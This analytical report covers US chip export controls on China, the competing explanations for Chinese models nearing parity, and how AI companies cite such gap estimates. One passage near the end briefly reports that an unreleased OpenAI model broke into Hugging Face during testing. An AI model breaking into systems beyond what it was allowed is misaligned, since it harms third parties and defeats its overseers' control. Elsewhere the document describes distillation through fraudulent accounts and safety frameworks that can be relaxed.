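The diffusion rule was one of several American export controls meant to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips. Whenever a Chinese model comes close to the frontier, some people conclude that the controls have failed. Others conclude that the controls need more time, that restricted chips are still reaching China, or that Chinese developers copy American models. Benchmark scores can't settle whether the controls work, because they don't show which chips a developer used or how good its model would have been with more of them.

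### The controls in December 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the world's leading supplier, could still sell China the H800, which stayed within the limits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned those sales a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules have since changed several times.

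| Nvidia chip | US rules on sales to China |
|---|---|
| H100 | Banned since its release |
| H800 | Allowed at first, banned from October 2023 |
| H20 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again three months later |
| H200 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Blackwell generation | Banned |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the US reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China. The H20 is less efficient for training models than for running them. The H200 is more powerful, and until 2026 the default was to refuse licences to export it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, Nvidia may ship China no more than half as many H200s as it ships to American customers, and an American laboratory must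 test samples first. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Few H200s reached China at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China also required import licences, and did not approve the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

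A rule on rented computing power, in effect since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed and would have needed about five months with 760.

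The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

### Four explanations for the same scores

Each explanation for near-parity makes different predictions, and most of the evidence that would separate them is not in any benchmark table.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would support it |
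|---|---|---|
| The controls failed | The gap stays small even as the American advantage in chips grows | A frontier-level model trained on few chips, all legally obtained |
| The controls have not yet taken effect | The gap widens once American developers train on newer chips and larger clusters | Purchase dates showing that Chinese models relied on older stock |
| The controls are leaking | The gap widens when officials close the leaks | Customs, sales and data-centre records |
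| Chinese developers copy | Chinese progress slows when access to American models ends | Account logs and training data |

Several explanations for how Chinese developers have stayed close can be partly true at once. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that they had probably done so through a combination of efficiency, smuggling, overseas computing, distillation and other factors. He also judged that the export controls had slowed them in the near term.

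Near-parity is weak evidence that export controls have failed, because the lag they add can be smaller than the disagreement between estimates of a model's total lag. In the earlier example, where the leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a follower with 1/*k* of the leader's compute trails by ln *k* / ln 24 years. If controls halved Chinese developers' compute, they would add 2.6 months to the lag. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed by more than that, ranging from about five weeks to six months.

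### Failure or delay

R1 prompted the first round of this argument. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because a shortage of chips had pushed its engineers to use them more efficiently. Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* drew the opposite conclusion in the same month. Amodei heads Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, but he explained his reasoning in enough detail for others to check it.

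Amodei first estimated that the price of training a model to a given level fell about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the leading American models by a factor of about two. A model that cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier would therefore be on trend. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with the "few $10M's" it cost to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

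Amodei then argued that DeepSeek had never been very short of chips. Press reports, which he acknowledged might not be true, said it had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two to three of what the major American developers had. He had earlier said that all 50,000 were H100s, but he corrected this to a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. Only the H100s must have been smuggled, since DeepSeek could have bought the others legally. It trained V3 entirely on H800s, so R1 is mainly evidence about the first, looser version of the controls.

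Amodei also thought R1 had appeared at an unusually good time for companies trying to catch up. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected the equality between them to end "rapidly" once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. He predicted that the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 would need millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

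The gap in compute has probably grown as he expected. Anthropic spends more than ten times as much as Z.ai and MiniMax, which fits his forecast, though his essay compared different companies. By the calculation above, a compute gap that grew from two and a half times to ten times would lengthen the lag from about three and a half months to almost nine. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro fits that prediction, but the estimates for K3 do not. Lags measured across many benchmarks have lengthened since R1, but much less than the difference in spending would suggest.

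Efficiency could explain part of this. Chan describes Chinese developers' work on compressed number formats and on models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Moonshot reported that K3's design used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's. But American developers also improve their methods, and they can adopt anything Chinese developers publish. Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute developed the modern transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, so it is not obvious that scarce compute leads to better methods than plentiful compute does.

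Compute appears to be short in China. After visiting Moonshot, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that its team was working in a "GPU-limited environment". Its researchers were shocked when he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-equivalent machines. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. Parity claims hardly reflect this shortage because they compare the best scores models can reach and leave out how many customers their developers can serve. Lambert notes that Chinese developers have had fewer users and could devote more of their compute to training. Controls could therefore restrict a Chinese company's business considerably while hardly affecting its benchmark results.

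Chan blames the shortage on limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even without the controls, Moonshot could not afford as many chips as OpenAI.

### Smuggled and rented chips

On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Blackwell servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot had used restricted chips, according to Schwartz. The relaxed H200 rules cannot explain K3, because Kessler described exports as minimal only two days before its launch.

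If Kratsios is right, K3 is not evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without the best American chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made this argument to Froman. He said China was becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its position, and proposed cutting it off from American computing power altogether. But the public evidence is an official's statement. It doesn't include the sales records or data-centre logs that would show how much of K3's training took place on those servers.

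The word "leak" also covers arrangements with different legal status. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company even if it receives them abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. The law was less clear about renting time on someone else's chips. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that the physical controls did not apply to renting, and the House passed his bill to extend them. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". A Chinese developer could therefore have trained on restricted chips without anyone smuggling them.

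The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore and Malaysia have opened investigations (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Megaspeed and Nvidia reportedly made $12 billion in deals, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

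Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Megaspeed is the first serious challenge to that argument, though nobody has established what share of its chips reached China. Legal sales can also be large. If Hopper chips cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter amounted to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 chips, more than DeepSeek's reported stock in January 2025.

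The November rule will test the leak explanation. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If rented chips were important, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, though models already in training would delay the effect by some months. The result will be hard to interpret, because Nvidia stopped its H200 sales in the same week and Chinese chipmakers are increasing production.

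### Copying

American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation since DeepSeek released R1. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. To judge the effect, Lambert, who has built open models, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

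| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Tokens on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 130 to 325 billion |

DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the number of examples the company used to train R1's small versions, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on V4. The other two totals are large enough to matter in post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, was trained on 20 billion tokens in one stage of post-training. All three totals cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected.

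Lambert still does not consider distillation a crucial factor. His main technical reason is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, which uses most of its compute to generate the attempts that a model learns from. Another company's model cannot supply those attempts. After K3's release, he wrote that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that although a frontier model's outputs give reasoning training a good start, Chinese progress would not slow greatly without them.

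The White House took the allegation further in a memo of 23 April, in which Kratsios alleged "industrial-scale" copying campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He added that the resulting models could appear comparable on selected benchmarks without matching the originals' full performance, according to ASIS International and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On that view, copying explains claims of parity on selected benchmarks better than it explains a short overall lag.

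In July Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out, which limits how much distillation could have contributed to K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's outputs in the last stages of training, but not in the months of pretraining before them.

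A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

McGuire offers other evidence of copying, including that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. That suggests Claude's outputs were in its training data, but doesn't show how they got there or how much they helped. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now train on the outputs of strong open models, so they need not use Claude or GPT directly. K3 is also strong at building web pages and weak at cyberattacks. This could be because it learned from a model whose safeguards block cyber requests, or because its developer trained it little on cyber tasks.

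Even K3's wins over Fable do not rule out copying, because a model distilled from another can outperform it. Claude Sonnet once outperformed Anthropic's larger Opus models, which Lambert attributes partly to Anthropic having distilled it well from them. The most informative test would be to cut off access and see whether Chinese progress slowed, but Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible.

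A House committee responded to the allegations on 22 April by advancing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls for further policy on the link between distillation and access to chips. Lambert says a developer short of chips can get more compute by buying a rival's outputs. He thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than restricting distillation, so someone who accepts his objection to the copying explanation has more reason to care about chip controls.

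### The case for selling

Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China does not depend on how good Chinese models are. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. After the accusations against Moonshot, he argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case in 2025, arguing that America should want the world to build on its chips and that Huawei would take any market America left. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest, as Anthropic does on the other side.

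The best evidence for this view concerns chips. Chan cites figures that put Chinese companies' share of their home AI chip market at 41% in 2025. Nvidia held 90% or more of that market before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. Chan concludes that controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. Limits on chipmaking equipment still hold that industry back, and he expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's.

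It is unclear how much American sales would change this. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips, and it kept limiting H200 imports even after the United States approved the sales. The Chinese government may not let Nvidia win back the market if it wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

Parity in peak ability may also be the wrong measure of whether export controls are working. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. If most customers are satisfied with last year's abilities, a six-month American lead would not stop them from choosing Chinese models.

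### Gap figures in official use

Officials and witnesses often support their advice on chips with a single estimate of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In testimony to the House Select Committee on 16 April, Chan said China's best models were behind by "several months or more". The testimony credits the accompanying chart to Artificial Analysis but links only to the company's home page, where the figures change with each new model. Four days later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which narrowly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 4.6 was only two and a half months older, so within a week the source Chan credited would have supported a smaller estimate. His statement was still fair, and Epoch AI's index supports it better, with an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023.

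The "3-6 months" in Representative Ro Khanna's August letter is the same range DeepSeek gave in April for V4 Pro's reasoning results alone. It still works as an estimate of the lag in overall ability, since most estimates for K3 fall within it.

McGuire gave the "6–8 months" lag in an interview rather than an official document, but it matches CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Both models came out before K3, so the range describes Chinese AI in the spring. McGuire used it after K3's launch to argue that China was holding its position, although most estimates of K3's overall lag were shorter.

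## How have AI companies acted on parity claims?

Companies cite the gap when they lobby governments, as officials do when they set policy. It is harder to tell whether parity claims change what companies build, release or hold back, because executives rarely explain their decisions in full and usually have other reasons for them.

### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document titled "We Have No Moat". Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote it and circulated it inside Google in April, according to Fortune (2023). Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, and that open-source developers were "lapping us". In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced the text as one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

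Sernau relied heavily on three chatbot comparisons. Vicuna had reached "parity" with Google's Bard, as judged by GPT-4. More than half the time, users either preferred Koala, a model from Berkeley, to ChatGPT or had no preference. Users chose Open Assistant, a volunteer project, 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. In his timeline, Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect" and noted that ChatGPT was still slightly ahead of Koala. He left out these cautions when he concluded that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that Google should not expect to catch up.

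The evidence was too weak for that conclusion. The Koala result would still be true if 48% of users had preferred ChatGPT, 25% had preferred Koala and 27% had no preference. ChatGPT was also no longer at the frontier, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. Experiments with imitation models soon showed that raters could like a model that copied ChatGPT's style but lacked its knowledge.

Sernau expected small models to win because developers could improve them cheaply. He was impressed by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Instead of training all 16.8 million numbers in a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a developer can train two thin grids with 65,536 numbers between them and add their product to the original. Sernau thought that many such corrections, each costing about $100, would add up and overcome a large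 model's head start.

That part of Sernau's forecast was wrong. He recommended concentrating on models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, but Kimi K3, which came much closer to the frontier than Vicuna had, has 2.7 trillion. The gap did not keep closing "astonishingly quickly" either. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Sernau also predicted that open models would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance, but he gave no date, so it can't be marked wrong.

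His commercial forecast was more accurate. He wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable in quality. Axios reported that by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so its rankings probably exaggerate the shift to open models. But Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive".

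Sernau advised Google to publish the weights of some small models, and it did so in February 2024 with Gemma. That his advice led to the release can only be inferred. Google ignored his larger warning that giant models were slowing it down, and kept building the large, closed Gemini models.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI submitted a proposal for the White House's AI plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It described R1 as "at best on par with several US models" and treated it mainly as a sign of where the competition stood.

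OpenAI's phrase "not wide" was fair, since R1 was about four months behind. Showing that the gap was "narrowing" takes at least two measurements, and OpenAI cited only one model. The gap between open and closed models had been shrinking. But the LessWrong study of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest around R1's release and grew afterwards, so OpenAI was probably describing a trend that had just ended.

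OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws, noting that state legislators had already proposed 781 AI-related bills that year. It wanted the government to keep the three tiers of countries in the diffusion rule but move more countries into the top tier, which would have no limits on computing power. OpenAI, which was defending itself against copyright lawsuits at the time, also asked that American developers remain free to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would use the same data anyway.

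OpenAI wanted most of these policies before R1 came out, and R1 gave it a new argument for them. OpenAI stated in the submission that it had taken the proposals from its Economic Blueprint, updating the one on copyright. It had first published the blueprint on 13 January, a week before R1's release.

### OpenAI's open weights

In the submission, OpenAI also called the choice between open and closed AI a false one, saying both were needed. It argued that making open models available abroad would encourage other countries to build on American technology. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI claimed that the larger model nearly matched its closed o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks.

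OpenAI said in its announcement that it released the models so that customers could run and adapt them on their own machines, researchers could study them, and organisations with small budgets could afford them. It also hoped that capable open models made in the United States would spread "democratic" AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC and other reporters that month that without such a release, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. He said this was a factor in the decision, though not the only one. His concern was how many people used Chinese models. Scores like R1's presumably helped those models spread, but that is an inference.

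In July 2026, Axios described other American companies as scrambling to fight back against Chinese open models. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model in the same week as Kimi K3. The company must have started work on its model long before K3 appeared, so K3 cannot have prompted it, although earlier Chinese releases might have.

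### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards. The reasoning is that a company's own model adds little risk, even with weaker safeguards, if an attacker can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included such a provision.

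OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can, for example, carry out attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development.

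OpenAI announced an exception when it introduced the framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", then "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set itself four conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
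- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but two weeks later its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

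A parity claim could lead a company to use such a clause too early, because "high-risk" refers to particular dangerous skills and parity claims usually concern other skills. Suppose OpenAI had considered the clause on 17 July 2026, when headlines announced that China had erased America's lead. Kimi K3 lacked comparable safeguards, so it met one of the clause's two conditions. Anyone who took K3's coding and office scores as a measure of overall ability might have thought it was high-risk too.

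A week later, the British and American tests showed that K3 was far behind the best American models at cyberattacks. If an American company had dropped its cyber safeguards to match Moonshot's, it would have given attackers abilities they could not get from K3.

OpenAI's first condition should prevent this mistake if the company applies it strictly. But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether it is met, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. None of the four conditions requires an outside test.

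The clause can also apply without parity, because the thresholds are fixed levels of ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The model was then six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. It is debatable whether this meets OpenAI's definition of High, since the published fixes pointed to the flaws, but a model behind the frontier could clearly reach that threshold.

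OpenAI added safeguards in the month after K3's launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to two events, neither of which involved a competitor. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cyber security, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. The company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold and required new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

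In the earlier example, where a leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year, losing a sixth of its compute to such overhead would set it back by about three weeks. OpenAI accepted a loss of roughly that size when an open Chinese model was, by some measures, only weeks behind.

### How much of the lead a wait would use

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He argued that companies could slow down together without giving up America's lead.

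He also wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than nearly every estimate of the lead, including his own estimate in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. If only American companies slowed down, a delay that long would eliminate the lead. His plan therefore also includes talks with China and continued export controls.

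In November he made a more specific proposal, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The company could still sell the model during that time, and its researchers could keep working with older ones.

The table shows how much of the lead one wait would use up if it delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese and open developers did not slow down.

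| Estimate of the lag | Length | Used by 60 days | Used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model on 3 December, Progress Index | 93 days | 65% | 97% |
| Open models in early 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months | 49% | 74% |
| Open models in cyber skills, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | 28% to 33% | 42% to 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | 8 months | 25% | 37% |
| China in dangerous cyber skills, Amodei | 6 to 12 months | 16% to 33% | 25% to 49% |

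The same 90-day wait could therefore use up a quarter of the lead or almost all of it. On the measure most favourable to K3, which puts its lag at 1.2 months, even a 60-day wait would have been longer than the lead. The cyber rows matter most for Amodei's argument because they measure one of the dangers he wants time to address.

The waits would also repeat with each new model. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay would be longer than the open models' lag on the Progress Index, and about half the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

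A wait of 60 to 90 days would shrink the American lead less if Chinese developers depend on American models. A developer that progressed only by copying those models would slow down with them, leaving the lead unchanged, while one that relied only on its own research would gain the full length of the wait. If Lambert is right that distillation contributes little, Chinese developers are probably closer to the second case, though developers can also copy one another's methods.

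In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that months are the wrong measure. America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let the American company do research 1.9 times as fast once AI does much of the work, so it could recover a 90-day loss of lead in about 100 days. But such a speed advantage should already be widening the gap, and the measured lags have grown only modestly since 2025. Parrack acknowledges that the lead is unreliable while China can distil American models or steal their weights, and says that pacing would have the benefit of allowing time to improve security.

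Lifland, by contrast, thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and America's lead is far shorter than that.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps than those Amodei wants the law to require. As an experiment, the company adopted a 14-day wait, which would use 15% of a 93-day lead. It also delayed training its next model by six weeks, but in Lifland's model that delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic may have chosen a shorter wait for itself because it fears losing ground, but this is an inference, and its American competitors are a more immediate threat than Chinese ones.

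### Who gains from which estimate

American companies can use a small gap between their models and Chinese ones to argue for policies that would benefit them. OpenAI did this in its requests on state laws and copyright. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported on 16 July that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Such controls would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Nvidia expects to gain from strong open models because they would increase demand for its chips, and it is expanding its own open Nemotron family.

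A large gap helps the same American developers with customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios notes that their valuations depend on frontier AI staying scarce. Customers also have little reason to pay more for Claude or GPT if an open model is just as good.

A large gap also makes a slowdown easier to defend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also argued that America's lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This is compatible with Anthropic's warning in July, because a shrinking lead can still be long enough for a short wait. Amodei also supports stricter chip controls, which would protect the lead that pacing reduces.

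A small gap with American models attracts customers and investment to Chinese developers. Yet DeepSeek volunteered that V4 Pro was three to six months behind on reasoning, and Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed the two best American models. Both companies described their own models more cautiously than OpenAI described the American lead.
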